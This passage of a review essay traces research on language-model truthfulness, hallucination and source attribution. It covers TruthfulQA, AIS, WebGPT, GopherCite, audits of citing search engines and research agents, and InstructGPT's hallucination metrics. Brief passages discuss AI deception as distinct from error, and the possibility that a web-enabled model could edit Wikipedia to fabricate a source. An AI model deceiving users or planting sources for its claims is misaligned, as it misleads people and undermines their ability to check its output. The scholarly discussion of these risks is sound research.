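The careful prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers, but mostly by making the answers less informative. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only three percentage points.

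Larger models were generally less truthful, which Lin and colleagues called *inverse scaling*. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the share of answers that were both true and informative (last column) did not fall between the smallest and largest models. Small models often gave true but empty answers, such as "You smash a mirror" to the question about the mirror, and larger models replaced many of these with confident answers, most of them false. The largest model therefore still gave more false answers. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where empty answers could not improve their scores.

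The researchers' choice of questions exaggerated the problem for the largest model. They tested their first questions on that model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without this check. On those 380, the average truth score, which gives partial credit, fell from 38 for the smallest GPT-3 model to 26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter one, then rose slightly to 28 for the largest. So the filtering does not fully explain the decline.

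Difficult wording could also have caused the false answers. To test this, the researchers changed one to three words in each question to make it an ordinary trivia or common-sense question. Larger models were more truthful on these questions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. The GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which the researchers had not used to choose the questions, also did worse at their largest size. These results make imitation a good explanation for many of the errors, although they do not show that any particular answer came from imitation.

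Inverse scaling did not last. By early 2022, Lin and colleagues had added results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences, and Gopher, a DeepMind model with more carefully filtered training text. On the multiple-choice test, the largest of the newer models were more truthful than the medium-sized ones. An Anthropic model still showed inverse scaling unless it was trained to behave as though it had seen a prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless. These results support the view that the decline in truthfulness came from imitating web text and not from size itself.

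Making models larger improved their scores slowly at first. If the trend were linear, an InstructGPT model with $10^{20}$ parameters would score 48%, compared with 95% for people, though the researchers expected faster progress. Other changes helped more than size. WebGPT, which could search the web, had the best results when models wrote their own answers, but it still scored well below the human participant.

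Scores on the benchmark have also become harder to interpret. Its questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a newer model may have seen them in training. Such a model could score high because it has learned these 817 corrections, and its score would be weak evidence of how it handles other misconceptions. Even in 2021, Lin and colleagues warned that a good score would not show that a model was truthful in specialized fields, long texts or extended conversations.

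### What they made of hallucination research

Alignment researchers knew of the work on hallucination but used little of it. Ziegler and colleagues compared their summarizers' errors with the 30% rate that Kryściński and colleagues had found. Stiennon and colleagues cited Maynez and colleagues' observation that models make up facts, and used it to argue that maximum likelihood training does not distinguish an important error from a harmless choice between synonyms. Kenton and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had worked on detecting deception in general AI-generated text. In that discussion they did not mention consistency metrics, which can find false or unsupported statements that might be part of a deception, although they do not measure deception itself.

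Lin and colleagues listed "avoiding hallucinations" among the concepts related to truthfulness. Their explanation of imitative falsehoods closely matched what NLP researchers had found in summarization, where models learned to add unsupported details because the reference summaries in their training data contained such details. Lin and colleagues did not discuss this similarity.

Evans and colleagues cited the retrieval experiments by Shuster and colleagues as evidence that GPT-3 would probably make several false statements in a long conversation. They thought these falsehoods usually did little harm because GPT-3 was wrong so often that most people knew not to trust it. They also thought its false statements were unlikely to be both believable and important, because the statements had not been selected for their effect on people. They worried more about models trained or prompted to pursue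 a goal, and cited the preference-trained summarizers as an example of how training can steer a model's statements.

This is close to Kenton and colleagues' distinction between error and deception, and it made most of what NLP researchers called hallucination the less urgent problem. But the argument depended on GPT-3 being unreliable. Evans and colleagues expected later systems to make fewer accidental mistakes and so be trusted more, which they thought would make lies more dangerous. Greater trust would also make the remaining mistakes more dangerous, because people are less likely to check the output of a system they trust.

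## Attribution to identified sources, 2021 to 2026

People can check a claim more easily if it comes with a source, and in December 2021 two groups published work based on this idea. Google researchers proposed a standard for judging whether a named source supports a generated statement, because they wanted one measure for summaries, dialogue and data reports. OpenAI researchers trained a model to collect quotations from the web, mainly so that human raters could judge its answers more accurately.

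### "According to P, s"

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues named the Google standard *Attributable to Identified Sources* (AIS). It starts from the *standalone proposition*, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only when someone said it. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies, but "He was 25 years old" does not, because it is unclear who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, because it is unclear when he was that age.

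Suppose a system produces a standalone proposition $s$ and supplies $P$, one or more passages from a larger collection such as Wikipedia. Then $s$ is attributable to $P$ if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, with the statement "According to $P$, $s$".

Many sentences in a conversation depend on what came before. In the paper's main example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, and the system answers that it was "Wonderwall Music", from November 1968. The user asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". To judge this reply, an annotator goes through three steps:

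1. Expand the reply into its *explicature*, a paraphrase that has the same meaning but makes sense without the conversation. Here it is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' came out."
2. Read the source. The Wikipedia passage gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968.
3. Ask whether, according to the passage, the explicature holds. Harrison turned 25 in February 1968, so it does.

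The passage never states his age, so the test allows some inference. (A figure in the paper has the system date the album to July 2006, more than four years after Harrison's death. The reply about his age would still pass, because its explicature does not mention the date. Only the earlier reply would fail.)

If the system had answered "the band was The Beatles", the reply would have no explicature (a clear meaning in context), because nobody had mentioned a band. The question "Have you heard that album?" has a clear meaning but makes no claim, so it cannot meet the standard either.

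It is harder to say how much background knowledge the listener may use. One passage in the paper gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A listener can conclude from it that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes only if they already know that these films make up the trilogy.

### Two stages of annotation

Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, and had five of them judge each output. Each annotator first saw the output and any earlier conversation, without the source, and said whether all the information was interpretable. The source was hidden because annotators might have used it to make sense of an unclear output. If the annotator found the output interpretable, they then saw the source and said whether it fully supported the output. A single unsupported detail made the whole output fail, and the majority vote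 decided the result.

They tested the method on about 200 outputs per system from four datasets: QReCC, ToTTo, Wizard of Wikipedia and CNN/DailyMail. QReCC contains conversations in which a user asks a series of questions, and ToTTo pairs tables with one-sentence descriptions. Both columns in the table below are percentages, and the last gives the share of interpretable outputs that were attributable.

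| Dataset | Output by | Interpretable | Attributable |
|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | T5 with the source | 99.0 | 87.9 |
| QReCC | T5 without the source | 57.8 | 25.2 |
| QReCC | People | 99.0 | 87.8 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 | 98.4 | 39.8 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 with control tokens | 99.5 | 92.4 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | People | 100.0 | 15.6 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Extractive system | 90.0 | 99.4 |
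| CNN/DailyMail | Abstractive system | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail | People | 86.0 | 54.1 |
| ToTTo | T5 | 91.1 | 86.6 |
| ToTTo | People | 83.9 | 91.0 |

Most scores were as expected. A model that never saw the source did badly, and a system that copied sentences did almost perfectly. But the attribution score has to be read together with the interpretability score. Annotators could interpret only 43.0% of the replies from a small T5 without training on QReCC. They judged 82.6% of those attributable, so about 36% of all its replies passed both stages.

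The low scores for human writing match the findings of earlier audits of dialogue and news data. One CNN/DailyMail reference summary said that the soccer club Blackpool was bottom of its league, though the article did not mention this. The journalist may have assumed that sports readers already knew.

Annotators agreed fairly well about attribution. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.69 for summaries to 0.79 for Wizard of Wikipedia. Two of the researchers also judged 50 examples each from QReCC and CNN/DailyMail, and the annotators agreed with them less, at 0.54 and 0.61. The researchers were stricter. For example, they rejected a reply about John Adams that the annotators had accepted, because its source said only "adams". The two groups agreed no more often than chance on whether summaries were interpretable, so the first stage is less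 reliable than the second.

### Why AIS does not test truth

Rashkin and colleagues checked text against a known source and deliberately did not judge whether its statements were true. They described this check as necessary but not sufficient for ensuring the text's quality, and left the quality of the source to separate measures. A system that repeats the wrong year from the memo about the Sydney Harbour Bridge therefore passes the check.

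This division lets a developer tell whether an error came from the system or its source. But a high AIS score gives users little protection if the system picks bad sources. AIS also does not measure relevance. One model was asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened and listed the bands involved, and its reply passed. Rashkin and colleagues warned that strict attribution can conflict with what people want from a casual chatbot, and they did not settle how to score systems that both inform and entertain.

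### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model read a summary of the question, its progress and the current page, then issued a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. When it finished browsing, it wrote an answer from the question and its saved quotations. Raters judged the sources as well as the answers.

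Most of the questions came from ELI5, a collection from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. They trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations, and a reward model to predict which answers people preferred. The best system generated 64 answers and returned the one with the highest predicted score. Raters preferred its answers to those of the same model without this selection 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning helped less, with raters preferring the resulting answers 58% of the time, and it added little when combined with selection.

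Raters preferred the best system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. When citations were removed, they preferred the system's answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. Unlike GPT-3 with a careful prompt, it almost always tried to answer.

Nakano and colleagues gave two reasons for requiring WebGPT to provide references. Raters can judge whether sources support a claim much more easily than they can research the claim from scratch, so they give more accurate feedback and agree more often. Users can also check the sources themselves. The researchers did not measure directly whether WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3, because raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations.

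They classified most hallucinations as *non-imitative* falsehoods, meaning that the model had failed at its training task, and cited Maynez and colleagues' work on summaries. This label fits a garbled paraphrase better than it fits the facts that summarizers had learned to add from their training data.

The same training could reward a model for picking convincing quotations that do not fairly represent the evidence. WebGPT also tended to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, it replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought." Citations could make such an answer look more authoritative. Nakano and colleagues also noted that a model that could fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a source for its claim. WebGPT could not do this because it could only search and follow existing links.

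### GopherCite

DeepMind's GopherCite gave a short answer with a single exact quotation. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built it from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They wanted to spare users the work of searching a whole web page for the relevant passage. The system sent the user's question to Google, showed the results to the model, and restricted its quotations to exact text from those pages. For a question $q$ and documents $c$, the model generated the answer first:

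$$P(\text{answer}, \text{quote} \mid q, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, c)\,P(\text{quote} \mid \text{answer}, q, c).$$

Training repeated a cycle:

1. The current model writes answers with quotations. Raters say whether each answer is *plausible* (a reasonable reply) and *supported* by its quotation, and which of two answers they prefer.
2. Gopher learns to imitate the answers that were both plausible and supported.
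3. RLHF then adjusts the model, using a reward model that had learned from 33,242 rated pairs by the end.

On 115 factual questions, 80% of the best version's answers were plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% of human-written answers with evidence from Wikipedia. Without reinforcement learning, the model's first answer passed 50% of the time, and choosing the best of 64 answers raised this to 80%. On 121 questions from ELI5, the best result was 67%. When the system said "I don't know" to the 30% of questions on which its answers had the lowest predicted rewards, the pass rate on the rest rose to about 90% for the factual questions and 80% for ELI5. The samples were small, and the results on the full question sets had margins of error of six or seven points.

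Results on TruthfulQA showed the limits of this approach. Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were true and informative, compared with 21.2% for the original Gopher without search. GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also cited the plot of *Fahrenheit 451* to say that firemen burn houses containing controversial books.

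Under the raters' instructions, an answer they knew to be false did not count as supported, which should have ruled out such answers. Menick and colleagues reported that raters seemed to know these answers were not literally true but accepted them anyway. The format made the problem worse, because few web pages state that Red Bull cannot make people grow wings, and a system that has to quote something therefore has no good evidence for the true answer. The system did better on the question of how much of the brain people use, because articles debunk the myth about it.

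A single quotation also cannot easily support a negative claim, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher. One study can look convincing to a reader who does not know that other studies failed to replicate it. Menick and colleagues therefore saw quotation as one tool among several, and suggested adding a second system that looks for evidence against the answer.

### Answers with sources and revised text

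*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues at Google, 2022) made attribution a task of its own, in which a system receives a question and must return an answer together with a passage that supports it. The researchers used human judgments as the standard and found that an automatic metric tracked them well enough to use during development. The metric used an entailment model in place of a human annotator, which made it practical to compare many designs.

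Gao, Pasupat and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, introduced a system that revises text a model has already written. Suppose the text gives 1923 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. RARR generates a question, such as when the bridge opened, and searches the web for evidence. If the National Museum of Australia's page gives 1932, the system detects the disagreement and changes the year, but tries to leave the rest of the text alone. The researchers measured both attribution and how much of the original text survived, because a system could get a perfect attribution score by replacing the whole text with a quotation.

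RARR can add sources to the output of models that do not cite any. But if the original sentence was already right, the source RARR attaches had no part in producing it.

### Citation precision and recall

By 2023, companies offered search engines that answered in prose with citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four of them in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), using human judges and two measures:

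$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{statements that need support}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Suppose an answer makes four claims. Two have a supporting citation, one has an irrelevant citation, and one has none. Recall is 50% and precision is 67%. Deleting the irrelevant citation would raise precision to 100% without making any more of the answer checkable, so a system needs to do well on both measures.

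Recall was 58.7% for Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI. Precision ranged from 63.6% to 89.5% across the four engines and averaged 74.5%, so about a quarter of citations did not support the sentences they accompanied. Like AIS, recall and precision do not measure whether the cited page is correct.

### Assistants and research agents in 2025 and 2026

Later audits still found many unsupported claims. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half the responses were not fully supported.

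In the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public service media organizations rated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. The German broadcaster DW, which took part in the study, reports serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major factual errors in 20%.

*Deep research* agents search many pages and write long reports. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) checks whether the web page behind each citation supports the claim. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 111 supported citations per report, far more than any other system, but Perplexity's agent cited sources more accurately. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for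 Claude with search.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of search engines and research agents, found lower accuracy, between 40% and 80%. The agents also gave very one-sided answers on debated issues. The two studies used different questions and procedures, so the gap does not show that accuracy fell. In DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

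These checks work only if the cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* therefore treats invented web addresses as a separate failure. A reader can find a dead link by clicking it, but has to read a real page to see whether it supports the claim.

Even experts struggle to verify these reports. *DeepFact* (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in reports on questions from their own fields. On test claims with known answers, the specialists were right only 60.8% of the time. WebGPT's raters had an easier job because the quotations were short and came with the answer.

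When several agents share the work in a research system, it is also hard to tell which agent introduced a mistake. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a method that samples sentences from each agent's output, skips those that need no citation, and calculates a separate error rate for each agent. The paper tests the method on three open-source systems, using 20 tasks from *DeepResearch Bench*.

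### Citations added after the fact

A source can support a statement without having influenced it. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that their method did nothing to ensure that GopherCite's quotation was the reason for its answer. The model generated the answer before the quotation, although the documents were in its context when it generated both.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, called a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also helped cause the model to make it. This is close to the interpretability sense of "faithful". Suppose a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany from what it learned in training, then searches for a passage to cite. The citation may be correct, but it is unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues called this *post-rationalization*. AIS does not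 distinguish faithful citations from post-rationalized ones. The difference hardly matters to a reader who only wants to check the fact, but it matters more to a doctor or lawyer who assumes that the system reached its answer by reading the cited document.

To look for post-rationalization, the researchers had Command R+, a model designed to cite retrieved documents, answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They copied a short phrase from each answer, typically two to four tokens, into a different passage and ran the model again. When they added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

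Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control. They subtracted the rate at which a model cited the passage without the added words:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{words added}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{no words added}).$$

In one of their examples, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the article was still available.

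With relevant but uncited passages, the effect was 14.0 percentage points on Natural Questions, the dataset Wallat and colleagues used. It was 9.1 and 14.8 points on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9 on questions about web text. The paper describes the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, but its counts add up to 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. These rates are far below the earlier 57%, but the studies used different models and prompts and chose the words differently. Wallat and colleagues also apparently counted only cases where the original phrase reappeared in the new answer.

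The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation in the answer counts, these passages have a citation rate of 100% even without the added words, so a high rate with the added words is not evidence of post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues say they looked for citations of the selected phrase, so it is unclear how much this affects their 55%. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the original claim, they found an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points.

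These experiments show that matching words can determine which passage a model cites, but they do not establish where the answer came from. The model may well have read about Ledger in the right article and then attached the wrong citation number. A model could also answer from memory and still give the same citation after the words are added, so the rates do not estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

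Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for correct final answers. Two had about the same rates as the original model, and the third was slightly worse. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. All the models received the same five passages and could not search. This kept the comparison fair, but the experiment did not test how the agents cite sources they find themselves.

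## How the two lines met in instruction-tuned models, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI and DeepMind trained WebGPT and GopherCite only to answer questions with supporting quotations. InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022, had to do whatever its customers asked. Some requests, such as summarizing an article, came with a source, while others, such as answering a general-knowledge question or writing a story, did not. Its developers therefore needed a standard of truthfulness that covered both kinds of task.

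### Honesty and its two substitutes

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them from about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and these rankings became the preference data for RLHF. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters this way.

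"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, adopted Askell and colleagues' aim of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. It explained "honest" as not fabricating information or misleading the user. It treated honesty as unmeasurable, because a model's beliefs could not be inferred from what it called "a big black box". Instead, it measured truthfulness, using TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the rate at which the model made up information on *closed-domain* tasks, such as summarization, where the output should contain only what is in the input. The paper called this made-up information "hallucinations" and warned that the two measures captured only a small part of truthfulness.

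So one of the two measures used in place of honesty was a test of faithfulness. The instructions for the final evaluations combined faithfulness and truth about the world in one definition, under which a truthful output had to be accurate and not mislead the user. For example, a summary should not add details that are missing from the input, and an output should not state clear falsehoods about the world, such as that Hillary Clinton has been in prison. These two rules agree for most tasks, but for the memo about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, the first supports 1923 and the second 1932.

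The contractors recorded hallucination as one of 11 yes-or-no labels, along with a rating of overall quality. On closed-domain tasks, they marked 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's as hallucinated. Part of this drop may come from InstructGPT being better at following the customer's instructions. Most of the test prompts came from people using an earlier InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 produced similar requests instead of an explanation, such as one to explain the theory of gravity. A model that fails to do the task in this way will also add material that is not in the input.

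The sample was modest too. Closed-domain tasks were 11.8% of the test prompts, or about 380 if that share holds for all 3,196, and the researchers pooled the three model sizes to get enough data. Contractors from the team that had produced the training data applied the labels. They agreed 73% of the time on which of two outputs was better, but that figure does not measure their agreement on hallucinations.

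### Results that point the other way

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the post announcing the models, also gives results for the version trained only to imitate the contractors' responses. The figures below combine all three model sizes.

| | GPT-3 | Imitation only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

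The post does not explain why its hallucination rate for InstructGPT is lower than the paper's 21%. By either figure, the model trained on preferences made up information more than twice as often as the one trained only by imitation. The imitation-only model had the fewest hallucinations but also the lowest TruthfulQA score, so which model looked better depended on which of these two proxies for honesty was used.

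One possible reason is that the imitation-only model said less. On TruthfulQA, an automatic grader judged 51.5% of the largest such model's answers true but only 27.1% both true and informative. For the largest InstructGPT, the figures were 71.2% and 68.9%. A model that says less has fewer chances to add unsupported details, but it also answers fewer questions. The contractors' priorities may also have mattered. They had to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they ranked outputs for training, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. The reward model could therefore have learned to score a fuller summary with an invented detail higher than a less detailed but faithful one.

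However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training. The imitation-only model in the table was trained for 16 passes over the example responses, while reinforcement learning started from a model trained for only two passes, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

A different part of the training probably explains another poor result. According to human judges, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT's training used the same kind of reward and penalty as OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, but added the term

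$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log P(z)\right],$$

which rewards the model for giving a high probability $P$ to passages $z$ from GPT-3's original training text, most of it from the web. The constant $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at standard NLP tests.

The researchers also trained versions without this term. The automatic grader rated a larger share of their answers true at all three sizes and with all three prompts tested. With the standard prompt, the smallest version was truthful 54.6% of the time, compared with 31.2% for GPT-3 and 29.7% for InstructGPT. So the web text, rather than the preferences, seems to have cancelled the smallest model's gains, which is consistent with imitative falsehoods.

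According to the paper's acknowledgments, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, pointed out that these automatic scores exaggerated the gains from reinforcement learning. Human judges found significant but small improvements. NLP researchers had started checking their metrics against human judgments to catch this kind of mistake.

InstructGPT also scored lower than GPT-3 on some public tests of answering questions from a supplied passage. On SQuADv2, where the model has to reply "Not in background" if the passage does not contain the answer, the largest InstructGPT scored 59.9 and GPT-3 scored 64.3. On DROP, which requires counting and comparing facts from a passage, InstructGPT scored 15.2 and GPT-3 scored 27.5. These scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence loses points. When the prompt included a few worked examples,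 InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 (69.9 against 69.8) and came close on DROP (33.3 against 35.3). Much of the gap therefore probably came from the form of the answers rather than from how well they followed the passage.

The closed-domain measure did not cover one of InstructGPT's more striking failures. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest model replied that "some experts believe" it helps the brain come out of its altered state. The model invented these experts, but the question came with no input text to check the answer against, so the answer could not count towards the 21%. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training prompts contained too few false premises. They also noticed the opposite fault, long hedging answers to simple questions, and thought the reward model might have learned it from contractors they had told to reward "epistemic humility".

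Later work raised more doubt about whether preference training makes models truthful. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained smaller open models on general-purpose preference data and found that their truthfulness scores fell. The data may explain the difference from InstructGPT, since OpenAI gave its contractors detailed instructions about truthfulness and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Model size may also explain it. In either case, a reward model can learn a preference for true answers only if the rankings contain one.

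### From "unsupported" to "false"

At the start of 2022, the standard meaning of hallucination still depended on a source. Ji and colleagues defined it as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They even included a language model reciting somebody's real telephone number from its training data, because the number does not occur in the input. As most people now use the word, this would be a leak of private information rather than a hallucination.

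The same survey also showed early signs of the change, noting that question-answering research had no standard definition of hallucination and mostly treated world knowledge as the source.

In the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's hallucination rate covers only closed-domain tasks and counts information "not present in the input." OpenAI's post about the model omits this restriction and says only that InstructGPT makes up facts ("hallucinates") less often. A reader of the post would reasonably have taken this as a claim about factual accuracy in general, which the hallucination rate did not measure.

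The broader meaning of "hallucination" was also more useful for a general assistant. Only 19.4% of the prompts OpenAI used to train the reward model were closed-domain. Customers mostly wanted help with writing, brainstorming and questions without a source text. A term limited to faithfulness would not cover a false answer to a question such as who was president in 1955.

Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that Glaese, McAleese and colleagues described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (September 2022), combined the two standards by supplying a source when it needed one. For a factual question, it could search the web and show the user a passage as evidence. As with GopherCite, raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the evidence supported it, and Sparrow's answers to factual questions met both criteria 78% of the time. Separate rules covered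 statements that no passage could support. For example, Sparrow was not to pretend to have a human identity, so claiming to have made togas from bed sheets would have broken this rule even if a source confirmed that togas can be made that way. In effect, the evidence requirement tested faithfulness to a passage, and the identity rule tested truthfulness about the speaker.

OpenAI named both meanings in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In a *closed-domain* hallucination, the model has to use only the information in a given context but makes up additional information. An *open-domain* hallucination is confident false information about the world, without reference to any particular input. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 avoided closed-domain hallucinations 29 percentage points more often than the latest GPT-3.5 model, and open-domain ones 19 points more often.

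Its general definition of hallucination is content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources", which is nearly the survey's wording with "untruthful" in place of "unfaithful". The definition still refers to sources, but an open-domain hallucination has no particular source, so the definition fits only one of the two types it is supposed to cover.

Readers can tell from the two names which standard applies, but the names do not settle the dispute over true additions. The correct year "2016" in a summary of the Goldsmith article would be a closed-domain hallucination if the model had to stick to the article, but it could never be an open-domain one. A rate that combined both types would count some true statements as hallucinations along with false ones.

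The first version of the survey by Ji and colleagues had two parts, one general and one on specific tasks such as translation and dialogue. A later version added a third part on large language models, which did not fit into a list of tasks because one model performed all of them.

Using one word for both problems can also make evidence look relevant when it is not. In a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, John Schulman of OpenAI argued that imitation causes hallucination. If a contractor writes an answer using knowledge that the model lacks, training on the answer teaches the model to make things up. He expected reinforcement learning to help if the reward penalized invention. InstructGPT hallucinated more after preference training than after imitation alone, but that doesn't refute his argument. OpenAI had measured closed-domain hallucination, in which a model adds information that is not in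 a supplied text, while Schulman was talking about questions that a model answers from memory.

### What alignment researchers took

InstructGPT drew heavily on NLP research. Ouyang and colleagues adopted the word "hallucination", used NLP datasets for reading comprehension, translation and summarization, and had people check outputs against a source text. Preference training also drew on NLP. They wrote that OpenAI's own work on summaries had been influenced by research that used human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation and other language tasks. The method alignment researchers brought to text generation was therefore already partly familiar in the field, although they applied it to a much wider range of requests.

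The paper drew far less on research into measuring faithfulness. It does not cite Maynez and colleagues' study of BBC summaries, or the consistency metrics FactCC, FEQA and SummaC. The team probably knew of this research, because earlier OpenAI papers on summaries and on WebGPT had cited Maynez and colleagues, and several people worked on more than one of these projects.

For summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, the InstructGPT paper reports only ROUGE-L. More than two years earlier, Kryściński and colleagues had found almost no correlation between ROUGE scores and factual consistency. A consistency metric would have been a natural addition, since both datasets include the source texts and such a metric can be computed without human labels. The paper also lists the same 12 scores for the news articles as for the Reddit posts, presumably because of a copying mistake.

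The labeling also did not use the earlier error types. A contractor who marked "hallucination" did not record which words were unsupported, or whether they distorted the input (an intrinsic error) or added to it (an extrinsic one). The label's description, information "not present in the input", fits extrinsic errors best and is a poor match for intrinsic ones, such as the summary that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. If contractors read the description literally, intrinsic errors could be missing from the 21%.

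A simple label was practical because the contractors handled stories, computer code and advice as well as summaries. FRANK's seven error types were designed for summaries, and even there annotators often disagreed about them. As a result, OpenAI could report a lower rate of hallucination but could not tell which errors had become rarer. The GPT-4 report describes using GPT-4 itself to find closed-domain hallucinations in its own outputs for training data. This does the same job as a consistency metric such as FactCC or SummaC, but the method is closer to the language-model judges that NLP researchers were starting to use.

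### What NLP researchers took

The clearest borrowing in the other direction is in the 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues, which listed WebGPT among the methods for reducing hallucination in question answering only two months after OpenAI published it. They grouped it with other changes to models and decoding, treating it as a technique for the problem they already had. WebGPT's developers had also presented it as a way to help people supervise AI systems.

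NLP researchers had separately been training models to follow instructions. Google's FLAN and the related T0 were trained on collections of existing NLP datasets with instructions added. When Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on the same collections, contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to the FLAN version's 78% of the time and to the T0 version's 79% of the time. The researchers thought this was partly because NLP datasets tend to cover tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18% of customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Hallucination research had also focused on tasks whose outputs could be checked against reference material, and the move to assistants took away much of the material its metrics needed.

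After that move, NLP surveys began to treat a user's instructions as something to be faithful to. In 2023, Huang, Yu and colleagues gave the example of a model that is asked to translate a question but answers it instead. They classed this as a "faithfulness hallucination", even though the answer was true. This extends the old idea of a source to the whole prompt, which is hard to imagine anyone doing before models took instructions.

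It is less clear that abstention came from alignment research. TruthfulQA gave credit for "I have no comment". With a prompt that encouraged this reply, one 6-billion-parameter model in the InstructGPT experiments was truthful 93% of the time but both truthful and informative only 19% of the time. However, *Know What You Don't Know* had already introduced SQuADv2, a reading test with unanswerable questions, in 2018, and dialogue researchers had also allowed for "I don't know" in the BEGIN labels. The two groups seem to have reached the idea separately, and they meant slightly different things by it. In SQuADv2, a model should decline when the passage lacks the answer, even if it could supply the answer from memory, whereas in TruthfulQA it should decline when it is not sure what is true.

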